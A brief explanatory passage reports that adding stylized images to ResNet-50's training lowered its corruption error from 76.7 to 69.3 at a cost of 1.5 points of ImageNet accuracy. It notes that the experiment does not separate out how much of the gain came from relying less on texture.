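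In the original experiment, adding stylized images to ResNet-50's training lowered its corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3 but also lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. The experiment does not show how much of the drop in corruption error came from relying less on texture.
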